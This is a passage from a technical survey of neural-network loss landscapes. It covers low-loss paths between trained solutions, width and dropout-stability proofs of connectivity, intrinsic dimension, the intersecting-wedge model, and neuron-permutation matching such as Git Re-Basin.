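More than one low-loss path can connect the same two solutions. Garipov and colleagues trained two paths between a pair of VGG-16 solutions that were 50 apart in weight space, and the bends of the two paths ended up 29.6 apart. In a smaller network, widening the fully connected layers from 300 to 1,000 neurons brought the highest loss on the path closer to the loss at its ends. The networks along a path also differ enough in their predictions to be worth combining in an ensemble.

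### Proofs for networks wider than their training sets

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that for some networks the set of weights with loss below any given threshold is connected. The first hidden layer must have at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, and the layers after it must become steadily narrower. The proof also assumes a fully connected network, a loss that is convex in the outputs, distinct training inputs, and an activation function such as leaky ReLU, which weakens negative signals without blocking them. With ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs 2N neurons.

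The proof generalises the idle-neuron trick from the toy network. It uses the table of first-layer outputs, which has one row per training example and one column per neuron.

1. Adjust the first layer, without changing the network's output, until the N rows are linearly independent. Some N neurons can then reproduce the contribution of all the others.
2. Let those N neurons take over, so that the rest are idle. Idle neurons can change their incoming weights freely, so move them to the values they need in the other network. By repeating this with the roles exchanged, give both networks the same first layer at constant loss.
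3. Because the rows are independent, the layers above can be adjusted to produce any outputs on the training data. Move the outputs of both networks in a straight line towards one shared, better set of outputs. Convexity keeps the loss from rising on the way.

In *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2021) reduced the sufficient width from 2N to N + 1 neurons for leaky ReLU and similar activation functions, and showed that N neurons can be too few. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, where h is at most N, fits the data perfectly, and h of the examples have linearly independent target vectors. At every perfect solution, the h × h matrix of hidden outputs on those examples must be invertible, so its determinant is nonzero. Swapping two neurons gives another perfect solution, but it also swaps two columns of the matrix and flips the determinant's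 sign. A path of perfect solutions between the two networks would have to pass through a point where the determinant is zero, so no such path exists.

The toy network is linear, so these theorems don't cover it, but with its single training example, its low-loss solutions also become connected at N + 1 neurons. With one neuron, the determinant is the weight a, which cannot pass through zero.

A layer of N neurons is enough to rule out poor valleys, meaning that from any starting point, some path leads to nearly the lowest possible loss without the loss ever rising. Nguyen notes that there may still be many separate good valleys. The older view's claim about the quality of minima therefore requires slightly less width than the claim that they are connected.

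Both widths are far larger than those normally used in practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 2021 theorem requires 50,001 neurons in the first hidden layer. Each image has 3,072 input values, so that layer alone would have 154 million weights. DenseNet-40-12 has about a million weights in total, and its layers have dozens or hundreds of channels. Nguyen states that the 2019 results do not apply directly to the networks in which the 2018 experiments found paths.

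In *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Baturin (2026) allows a small barrier and studies how it shrinks as the network gets wider, regardless of the number of training examples. The network has n inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the objective penalizes the absolute size of the output weights. The loss must be convex and change at a bounded rate as the output changes. When n is at least 2, the barrier between near-optimal solutions is at most a constant times m^(−1/(n+1)).

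The argument is that a wide network contains many near-duplicate neurons, because only a limited number of directions fit on a sphere without some of them nearly coinciding. Merging these neurons raises the loss only slightly and frees some of them to take on the weights of a good smaller network. A path from each solution can reach the same smaller network, so the two paths together connect the solutions.

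Halving this bound for a network with n inputs requires 2^(n+1) times as many neurons. With two inputs, this is 8 times as many, but with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it is about 10²³⁶ times as many. Actual barriers can be much lower than the bound. In Baturin's experiments on synthetic data, the largest remaining rise in loss across 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons was 0.0000166.

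### Proofs for solutions that tolerate losing neurons

Low-loss solutions can be connected without extreme width if they are dropout-stable. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, call a solution ε-dropout-stable if, for every hidden layer, one can delete at least half the neurons in that layer and in all the hidden layers above it, rescale the remaining ones, and raise the loss by no more than ε. Dropout training switches neurons off at random, but the definition requires only that one suitable set of deletions exists.

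Any two ε-dropout-stable solutions, A and B, are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε. The path is built from two kinds of move. The first changes the output weights in a straight line between two good settings, which keeps the loss low because the loss is convex in those weights. The second changes the incoming weights of a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, which doesn't affect the loss. Applied from the top layer down, these moves turn A into a version with half its neurons idle. The idle neurons are then given the weights of a version of B that uses only half its neurons, and the output weights are shifted over to them. Reversing the first procedure then restores the full B. The number of straight segments in the path grows in proportion to the network's depth.

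Under the stronger assumption that noise injected in one layer has little effect on the layers above, a path of ten segments is enough. The upper bound on the rise in loss is then proportional to one over the square root of the narrowest hidden layer's width, ignoring logarithmic factors and holding the other measures of stability constant.

These conditions are much closer to practice. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that convolutional networks with only 32 filters per layer, trained on MNIST without dropout, were fairly dropout-stable. They also used their construction to build a path between two VGG-11 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout. The training loss stayed fairly low along this path, whereas on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

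*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves a similar lemma for multilayer networks. According to Baturin, the paper shows that SGD's solutions become more dropout-stable as the network widens, so the barriers between them vanish.

Some low-loss solutions do not satisfy the assumption of dropout stability. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of that width has disconnected global minima, even though a network with two hidden neurons fits the data perfectly. This is compatible with Nguyen's theorems because the dataset is chosen after the width and can contain more examples than the network has neurons.

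### Later searches

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, built the path step by step instead of bending a line. Their method starts at A, and each iteration moves the weights of one or more layers slightly towards B. It then rescales those weights, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks their spread. Next it trains the network for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and rescales again. The successive networks form the path.

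They ran the search 200 times for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they ran it 40 times for ResNet18 and 10 times for a compact transformer. The training loss stayed below 0.1 along every path. In LeNet5 all the layers could move at once, but in ResNet18 and the transformer they had to move in a carefully chosen order.

ResNet18 networks trained with the Adam optimiser tended to end in sharp minima, and the walk found no low-loss path from these minima until the researchers changed the training settings. The test loss also rose along the ResNet18 paths.

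In October 2026, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* applied the same algorithm with a much stricter threshold of 0.001. The networks had learned addition modulo 97, a task on which networks can fit the training examples long before they generalise. On the full set of sums, the algorithm joined pairs of independently trained networks.

All these networks predict a class or the next word. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested one pair each of two other types: a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, a small model that learns to match photographs with captions. The researchers changed the order in which layers move and used Adam for the repair steps. The searches took 59 and 77 hours on one graphics processor.

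The diffusion model's training loss peaked at 0.03, compared with 0.17 using the elastic-band method. For NanoCLIP, it peaked at 0.09, compared with 6.69. Yao and colleagues also checked 20 points between each pair of consecutive NanoCLIP networks, and the highest loss rose by less than 5.3%. Networks midway between the two diffusion models generally produced worse images than either end, even though their training loss was about the same.

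### Solutions of different optimisers

Most of these experiments joined networks trained in the same way. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, asked what happens when the optimiser changes. AdamW, the standard choice for large models, adapts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer method, updates each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across directions. Both also shrink the weights slightly at every step, at a rate λ called the weight decay.

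According to earlier theory, each optimiser can converge only to solutions whose weights are within a certain limit. For AdamW, no weight can exceed 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. For Muon, the limit applies to the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Zhang and colleagues studied the set of all zero-loss solutions within an optimiser's limit. This set contains every zero-loss solution the optimiser could converge to, and perhaps others.

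Proofs that the whole zero-loss set is connected do not show that the solutions within a weight limit are connected, because a path between two of them may exceed the limit. The two-neuron linear toy network gives an example. If no weight may exceed 1/√2, about 0.71, in absolute value, each product aᵢbᵢ is at most ½, so both must equal ½ to sum to 1. This leaves four isolated solutions, one for each choice of the two neurons' signs. Adding a third neuron reconnects them, because any neuron can become idle while the other two contribute ½ each, and can then change sign. Muon's limit instead caps the lengths of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) at 1. The solutions within that limit form the circle (cos φ, cos φ, sin φ, sin φ), which is connected and contains the four isolated points.

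For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that each optimiser's set is connected if the network is wide enough. With Muon, 4P neurons suffice, where P is the number of different subsets of training examples that a single neuron can respond to. Neurons that respond to the same subset and have output weights of the same sign can merge without breaking the limit. After merging, at most 2P neurons are active, so at least half are idle and can be used to move between solutions. AdamW needs a different argument, which gives a finite width that depends on the data and the weight decay.

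For 100 examples with two inputs each, P is about 200, so the theorem requires about 800 neurons. With d inputs, P can grow as the number of examples raised to the power d − 1.

In wide networks, the sets of solutions that two optimisers reach may overlap or be disjoint, depending on the weight decay. Disjoint sets need not have a loss barrier between them, since a path may pass through zero-loss solutions that belong to neither. In narrow networks, there can be a barrier. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the zero-loss set is split into several disconnected pieces, and AdamW and Muon converge to different pieces. The loss must rise by a provable amount along every path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution, while two solutions from the same optimiser are connected by a zero-loss path.

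They found no such separation when they trained GPT-2, a language model, from scratch. Low-loss paths connected two AdamW solutions to each other, two Muon solutions to each other, and an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, although loss rose substantially along the straight line between solutions. The singular values of the weight matrices still differed by optimiser. AdamW produced a few unusually large values, while Muon's values were more concentrated. This pattern stayed the same along paths between solutions from the same optimiser, and changed smoothly along paths from one optimiser's solution to the other's. Some of the networks on the paths between optimisers generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of data.

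### From connected pairs to one region

Tian and colleagues conclude from their successful searches that the low-loss space is "fully connected". A path with low loss at densely spaced points is strong evidence that the two solutions it joins are connected, however much tuning the search needed. A failed search is much weaker evidence of a barrier. For example, the elastic band method's path between two NanoCLIP networks reached a loss of 6.69, but another algorithm joined the same networks at 0.09.

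How strongly connected pairs support a single connected region depends on how many pairs were sampled. Suppose each training run ends in one of several separate pieces with fixed probabilities, and the 40 ResNet18 searches used independent pairs. If random pairs ended in different pieces more than 7.2% of the time, the probability of all 40 searches succeeding would have been below 5%. So, with 95% confidence, at least 96% of runs end in the same piece. The ten pairs for the compact transformer lower that bound to 85%, and the single pair for NanoCLIP provides almost no evidence.

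These percentages come from training runs that all used one recipe. Solutions that training never reaches may be arranged differently, as in the binary perceptron. Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset showing that wide networks can have other low-loss pieces. The narrow example with AdamW and Muon also shows that tests with one optimiser can miss a piece that another optimiser reaches.

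Whether low-loss solutions form one connected region also depends on the loss threshold, and at a high enough threshold the answer is trivially yes. Garipov and colleagues describe a path that joins any two ReLU networks of the same design without batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network. The first half of the path multiplies all the first network's weights by a factor s and the biases of layer i by sⁱ, with s falling from 1 to 0. In a network of H layers, this multiplies the outputs by s^H, so the predicted classes stay the same until the weights reach the origin. The second half goes from the origin to the second network in the same way. Because accuracy is preserved everywhere except at the origin, constant accuracy alone is weak evidence of connectedness.

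The loss rises on this path, but for ten classes it never exceeds 2.3. This is because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the outputs and equals 2.3, the loss of guessing evenly, when all outputs are zero. Every pair of solutions is therefore connected at a threshold of 2.3, regardless of the landscape at lower losses. Tian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which is 23 times lower, and the loss of 0.0046 on the DenseNet-40-12 paths is 500 times lower.

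Two solutions that are connected at one loss threshold stay connected at every higher one, but not necessarily at lower ones. The region can also gain a separate piece as the threshold rises past the minimum of another valley with higher loss. The DenseNet-40-12 solutions on CIFAR-100 have a loss of about 0.010, and the paths found between them peak at about 0.081. At thresholds somewhat above 0.081, these solutions therefore lie in one connected piece. At 0.02, each solution is inside the low-loss region, but the known paths leave it. Lower paths may exist, because the search gives only an upper limit on the loss needed to connect two solutions, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the region is connected at that threshold.

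## The view that low-loss regions are intersecting high-dimensional wedges

A low-loss path between two solutions shows little about how wide the low-loss region is or in how many directions it extends. Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, modeled the whole region as a set of intersecting wedges, each long in most directions and short in the few that remain. In their model, the low-loss paths between solutions run through the places where wedges intersect. They proposed it partly to explain why a network can train well when it is free to move in only a tiny fraction of the directions in its parameter space.

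### Training in a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, confined training to a random flat slice of parameter space. For a network with D weights, they drew a random starting point θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and then froze both. The weights were

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

and training could adjust only the d numbers in z. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one. They called that value of d the intrinsic dimension. They did not require full performance because the dimension needed for it varied widely and could come close to D when the normally trained network was very well tuned.

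In a test problem with a known answer, 1,000 weights must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions, and training in random d-dimensional slices first succeeded at d = 10. In this case, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of conditions.

For real tasks Li and colleagues measured the following values:

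| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

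The first network needed only 0.4% of its dimensions. Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added a free direction to the set of solutions. The task mattered much more than network size. Memorising random labels for 50,000 images took 3.8 dimensions per label.

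These values depend on modest targets, such as an accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, even 40% of the dimensions were not enough. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment many times at each dimension d and found that the success rate jumped sharply from 0 to 1 as d passed a threshold. The threshold rose with the accuracy they demanded and fell when the slice passed through a point reached after a few steps of ordinary training. They explained the jump geometrically. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that estimates the threshold from the curvature of the loss and the position of the starting point.

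A pretrained language model is an extreme case of a good starting point. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) cites intrinsic dimensions of about 200 to 1,600 for adapting RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, to two language-understanding tasks. Random slices are hard to optimise in larger models, so *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures a related quantity using low-rank changes to the weight matrices. In small networks, *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reduced the required dimension about tenfold by taking the slice from the path of an ordinary training run. A well-chosen slice can therefore need far fewer dimensions than the intrinsic dimension, which is defined for random slices.

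### Slices at different distances from the origin

Standard random initialization puts a network's starting weight vector at nearly the same distance from the origin every time. If the N weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the length of the vector is almost always close to σ√N when N is large. The starting points therefore lie in a thin spherical shell, and a random low-dimensional slice through one of them is almost tangent to the shell.

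In *The Goldilocks zone*, Fort and Scherlis (2018) moved the slices inwards and outwards. Training worked as well on slices that started inside the usual shell as on those that started on it, but accuracy dropped steeply on slices that started outside. When Fort and Scherlis instead forced the weights to stay on a sphere of fixed radius, training worked well only near the usual radius. The results differ because every other point on a slice tangent to a sphere is farther from the origin than the point of contact, where training starts, so a network can reach the shell from inside but not from outside.

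Fort and Scherlis concluded that the intrinsic dimension depends on the starting radius. They named the favourable range of radii the Goldilocks zone and found that the loss there curves upwards in an unusually large share of directions. Distance from the origin may not be the underlying cause, because *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) recreates the zone without rescaling the starting weights. It changes the softmax temperature instead, which divides the network's outputs before they become probabilities.

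Fort and Jastrzebski found that, at a given radius, the choice of random slice made little difference. They took this to mean that good solutions are spread everywhere, so densely that even a low-dimensional random slice reliably hits them.

### The toy landscape

To build a landscape with this property, Fort and Jastrzebski took a space of D dimensions and chose a number n slightly smaller than D. For every possible choice of n coordinate axes, they placed one wedge that extends without limit along those n axes and has almost no thickness along the other D − n. The loss at a point P is its distance to the nearest wedge. To compute it, sort the absolute values of the coordinates so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_D, and take

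L(P) = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_(D−n)²).

The loss is zero when at least D − n coordinates are zero.

With D = 5 and n = 3, there are ten wedges, one for each choice of three axes. The points (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) lie on different wedges, and both have a loss of 0. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5), has a loss of √0.5, or about 0.71, because its two smallest coordinates are both 0.5. The loss stays at 0 along a path that first shrinks the first two coordinates to zero, reaching (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and then raises the last two to 1, because at least two coordinates are zero throughout.

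The corner of this route, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), belongs to both wedges. The only long direction they share is the third axis, so the corner has four short directions, compared with two at each end. The number also roughly doubles in high dimensions if D − n is small compared with D, because two wedges chosen at random then have few short directions in common. Their intersection has about 2(D − n) short directions.

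There is no reason to expect real low-loss regions to line up with the coordinate axes. Fort and Jastrzebski checked that their conclusions did not depend on the wedges' alignment with the axes, the exact angles between the wedges or the number of wedges.

### Why a slice needs D − n dimensions

A point lies on a particular wedge if its D − n short coordinates are all zero. A position within a d-dimensional slice is given by d numbers, and each coordinate changes linearly with them. Finding a point where the slice meets the wedge therefore means solving D − n linear equations in d unknowns. For a random slice the coefficients are random, so a solution almost surely exists if d is at least D − n and almost surely doesn't if d is smaller. In the five-dimensional example, a random line can bring any one coordinate to zero but never two at the same point, so it misses all ten wedges, while a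 random plane meets all ten.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proved this threshold for flat sets that extend without limit. They also proved that the union of a list of such sets, even an infinite list, has the same threshold as its largest member. Adding more wedges does not make a slice that is too small more likely to hit one, because it misses each with probability 1.

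Fort and Jastrzebski trained in random slices of the toy landscape and found the expected limit at D − n dimensions. If the MNIST network with an intrinsic dimension of 750 had this structure, each wedge would have 750 short directions and 198,460 long ones.

The number of wedges matters if a small positive loss is acceptable. Suppose a point has 199,210 coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and each wedge has 750 short directions. The point is then about 27 away from any wedge fixed in advance, but only about 0.07 from the nearest one, because 750 of its many coordinates will be nearly zero. A random starting point in this landscape is therefore almost a solution, unlike an untrained classifier. This makes the complete set of axis-aligned wedges too dense to be realistic, even though its threshold for reaching exactly zero loss is correct.

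### Random steps near a wedge

A wedge does not look like a wedge to someone who explores it with random steps. Take a point on a wedge with the same dimensions, 198,460 long and 750 short, and set all its long coordinates to 1 so that no other wedge is close. A random step of length 10 changes each coordinate by about 0.02. The changes along the long axes cost nothing. Those along the 750 short axes combine to raise the loss to about

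10 × √(750/199,210) ≈ 0.61.

Almost every random direction gives the same result to within a few hundredths. The loss therefore seems to rise about equally in every direction from the point, although it is exactly constant along 99.6% of the axes.

The well also appears around points that are not on the wedge. From a point at distance 1 from the wedge, a step of length 1 in the right direction would bring the loss to zero, but a random step of length 10 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.17. Very short random steps lower the loss about half the time, but only very slightly, because they are nearly perpendicular to the one useful direction.

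Fort and Jastrzebski trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from three random starting points and saw similar wells. They plotted the training loss on planes near the three networks at four stages of training. Each network was in its own patch of low loss, with high loss between the patches. The weights moved away from the origin during training, so the successive patches formed what they called radial tunnels. Such plots cannot distinguish separate tunnels from wedges that cross outside the plane.

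### Connectors in real networks

To look for crossings, they searched for connectors with a simpler method than those of Draxler and Garipov:

1. Draw the straight line between two solutions and mark several points along it.
2. At each point, set up the hyperplane of D − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the line.
3. Start at the marked point and lower the training loss, moving only within that hyperplane.
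4. Join the resulting points with straight segments.

The points move independently, so their displacements from the line provide information about the landscape. The plotted results are for a network with three convolutional layers of 16, 32 and 32 channels, trained on CIFAR-10. The search found low-loss connectors between its solutions. Displacements within the first half of a connector pointed in similar directions, as did those within the second half, but the two groups were nearly perpendicular to each other.

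Wedges would produce this pattern. On the line from A to B, the coordinates that are zero at A grow steadily. In the first half of the line they are still small, so A's wedge is nearest, and shrinking them back toward zero reduces the loss fastest. In the second half B's wedge is nearest, and the coordinates that are zero at B have to shrink instead. In high dimensions the two sets of coordinates hardly overlap, so the displacements toward the two wedges are nearly perpendicular.

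Not every low-loss connector has this pattern, however. If a path consists of two straight segments that meet halfway, all its displacements from the line are parallel, as on the route through (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths of this kind between real solutions. The perpendicular halves therefore indicate only where descent goes when it starts from the line.

The predicted labels changed steadily over the first half of the connector and stayed constant over the second. Fort and Jastrzebski interpret this to mean that each wedge corresponds to one function. That interpretation fits the second half better than the first, where the labels kept changing.

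They also counted short directions in a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They found about 300 at the solutions and more in the middle of a connector, as expected where two wedges cross. They point out that 300 is close to the intrinsic dimension that Li and colleagues had measured for a convolutional network, and under the wedge model the two numbers must be equal. But Li and colleagues' figure of 290 is for LeNet on MNIST digits. Because the networks and datasets differ, the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

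### Connectors among many solutions

If wedges intersect in pairs, larger groups of them should intersect too. Fort and Jastrzebski defined an m-connector as an m-dimensional low-loss surface that joins m + 1 solutions (an ordinary path is a 1-connector). To find one, they took points inside the flat shape whose corners are the solutions, such as a triangle for three solutions, and lowered the loss from each point within a hyperplane of D − m dimensions.

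Fort and Jastrzębski found m-connectors, which are m-dimensional low-loss surfaces joining m + 1 solutions, for m up to 10. This is a stronger result than connecting the solutions in pairs, because three low-loss paths could form the sides of a triangle with high loss inside. The wedge model also predicts that the number of short directions in the middle of a connector should grow with m, because a point shared by m + 1 wedges has the short directions of all of them. If each wedge had 300 short directions, the middle of a connector between three solutions would have about 900. The measured number increased with m.

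Two years later, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found such surfaces in VGG-16, a much larger network. They built the surfaces from simplexes, which generalise triangles and tetrahedra to any dimension. The trained solutions are fixed corners, and the method adds further corners one at a time, training each to lower the average loss at random points on the surface. A small reward for volume keeps the surface from collapsing. One surface joined seven CIFAR-10 solutions through nine added corners.

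To estimate the dimension, Benton and colleagues joined two solutions through as many shared corners as possible. All 25 networks they sampled from each surface classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. The volume fell from a maximum of about 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴ when they added the eleventh corner, so they put the dimension of the low-loss region at 10 or more. This confirms that the region is more than a network of thin paths, but it is far from testing the wedge model's claim that the region extends in almost every dimension, and the search itself may have limited the estimate to ten.

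### Tunnel width and training settings

Fort and Jastrzebski also measured the angular width of the tunnel around a solution, which is how far the weights can move before the loss becomes high. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the width depended on four training settings:

| Setting increased | Effect on the tunnel |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Wider |
| Batch size | Narrower |
| L2 penalty on large weights | Wider, until the penalty is too strong |
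| Dropout rate | Wider, until the rate is too high |

A high learning rate and a small batch both make training noisier, so they plausibly have similar effects. Fort and Jastrzebski acknowledge that these results do not directly confirm the wedge model.

The wedge model shows why tunnel width is hard to interpret. A random step of length a raises the toy loss by a√((D − n)/D), so cutting the number of short directions from 300 to 75 doubles the tunnel's width. Making each short direction half as steep would also double it, so width alone cannot distinguish fewer short directions from shallower ones. The L2 penalty also pulls the weights towards the origin, where the same absolute width spans a larger angle, so the tunnel may appear to widen when only the radius has changed.

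### Built-in results and predictions

Some of the model's successes follow directly from its assumptions. Fort and Jastrzebski call the connectivity between low-loss points "in-built", and the high loss on the straight line and the slice threshold of D − n also follow from the shape they chose. They chose that shape because earlier experiments had found these properties in real networks.

The perpendicular halves of a connector, the extra short directions in mid-path and the m-connectors are better tests of the model, because the wedge shape was not chosen to produce them. The model also predicts when averaging the weights of several networks fails. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer thought the approach risked overfitting to known phenomena and considered none of the new findings as striking as the low-loss paths of 2018. Another could not follow how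 the wedges were constructed. The plotted experiments all used small convolutional networks, although Fort and Jastrzebski report repeating them with fully connected networks and on other datasets.

Other shapes can also account for the successful predictions. A single flat set of solutions, like the 990-dimensional one in Li and colleagues' example, has the same slice threshold and no barriers. A single curved surface can have barriers on straight lines between solutions and low-loss paths around those barriers, as in the two-neuron toy network. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) accounts for training in random slices with a different simple model, which also reproduces the few directions of high curvature in real classifiers. The experiments support a high-dimensional, connected region with barriers on straight lines, and the wedge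 is one convenient shape with those properties.

### What a union of flat pieces leaves out

No distance from the origin is special in the toy landscape. Multiplying all of a point's coordinates by ten keeps it on the same wedge, so a slice ten times farther from the origin meets the wedges exactly when the original slice does. In real networks, by contrast, Fort and Scherlis found that accuracy drops sharply once the slice starts too far from the origin.

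The toy and real landscapes also differ at the origin. All the toy wedges meet there, so the toy loss is zero along the straight line from any solution to the origin. In a real ten-class ReLU network, the loss near the origin is about 2.3, the same as from giving every class equal probability, so if real wedges intersect at low loss, they must do so elsewhere.

*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes a different hub. It conjectures that in sufficiently wide networks, straight low-loss lines connect one solution to all the others SGD can reach, once the neurons are suitably relabelled. In a theoretical analysis, *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) identifies similar hubs, which are solutions that classify the training examples by a very large margin. The paths from these hubs are arcs along which the length of the weight vector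 stays fixed.

Flatness is the assumption that matters most for interpreting the intrinsic dimension. Araya and colleagues compare a plane with the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space. Both are two-dimensional. A random line almost surely meets the plane, but a random line or plane can miss the sphere. Only a slice of the full dimension is certain to meet a bounded set. Curvature and limited extent can therefore raise the threshold above D − n but never lower it. A low threshold is still good evidence that the solutions have many free dimensions, but a high one, as on ImageNet, may mean either few free dimensions or a small or strongly curved region.

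There is direct evidence that low-loss regions bend. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) trained curved low-loss paths without fixing their ends in advance. Control points define each path and span a flat space that contains it. Only a small part of that space's volume had low loss, so they instead explored a tunnel that follows the path's bends.

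## The view that solutions share one basin once neurons are relabelled

Solutions connected by low-loss paths or intersecting wedges still have barriers on the straight lines between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these barriers exist because each training run puts its neurons in a different order. Their informal version is that most SGD solutions belong to a set in which each solution's neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two solutions. These solutions would then share one basin in the strict sense, and the other basins SGD reaches would be reordered copies of it.

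In the two-neuron toy network, the line between (1, 1, 0, 0) and its reordering (0, 0, 1, 1) has a barrier of 0.25. The midpoint averages each working neuron with an idle one, so each neuron contributes 0.25 and the output is 0.5 instead of 1. Swapping the two neurons of the second solution turns it into the first, which removes the barrier.

Entezari and colleagues leave out the rescaling of weights between layers. SGD tends to find solutions whose layers are balanced in scale, so separate runs seldom differ much by rescaling, but each run is equally likely to end with its neurons in any order.

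### Early tests

The conjecture applies only to networks wider than some unspecified threshold. Entezari and colleagues proved a version for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. After a suitable reordering of the hidden neurons, the output of the blended network differs from the blend of the two networks' outputs by an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), for h hidden neurons and d inputs. At that rate, halving the difference takes 256 times as many neurons when there are two inputs, and far more for images, which have many more inputs.

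The right order of neurons is hard to find for trained networks, because trying every order is practical only up to about sixteen neurons. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of possible orders for ResNet50 at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Entezari and colleagues tried simulated annealing, a form of random search, which removed the barrier between some shallow networks trained on MNIST but made no progress with VGG and ResNet networks.

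They therefore also tested the idea indirectly, by randomly reordering the neurons of one trained network and measuring the barriers between the resulting copies. Across more than 3,000 networks, these barriers changed with width and depth in almost the same way as the barriers between separately trained networks. This is the expected result if separate runs find reordered versions of one solution. But as Ainsworth and colleagues object, it would also happen if there were several unrelated families of solutions, with similar barriers within each family and between them.

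### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced random search with weight matching, which looks for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of the two vectors. For one hidden layer, the similarity of neuron i in A and neuron j in B is

S(i, j) = (incoming weights of i) · (incoming weights of j) + (outgoing weights of i) · (outgoing weights of j).

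The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose a hidden layer at random and keep the order of neurons in every other layer fixed.
2. Compute S(i, j) for every pair of neurons in that layer.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and reorder B's neurons accordingly.
4. Go on to the other layers, and repeat the whole cycle until nothing changes.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, like assigning n workers to n jobs, one each, at the lowest total cost. Fast exact methods exist for solving it. In the toy example, the first neuron of (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second neuron of (0, 0, 1, 1) have a similarity of 2. All other pairs have a similarity of 0, so the best pairing swaps the neurons.

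With more than one hidden layer, finding the best order of neurons for all layers together is NP-hard, because reordering one layer changes the weights that the next layer receives. The layer-by-layer method always stops, since the total similarity never falls, but it may stop short of the best order. For two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, the midpoint network classified about 7% of images correctly after one pass through the layers and 51% after the passes were repeated until the method stopped.

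Weight matching needs no data and took 33 seconds for ResNet50. Ainsworth and colleagues also tested two methods that do use data. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training examples, and it gave about the same results as weight matching. The other method trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It takes much more computation and gave slightly lower barriers.

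All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. ResNet-20 networks of standard width trained on CIFAR-10 still had a barrier after matching, and it shrank to zero only when the layers were much wider. *BUMP* puts the required width at 16 to 32 times the standard width. For ResNet50 at standard width on ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

### Why blended networks lose their signal

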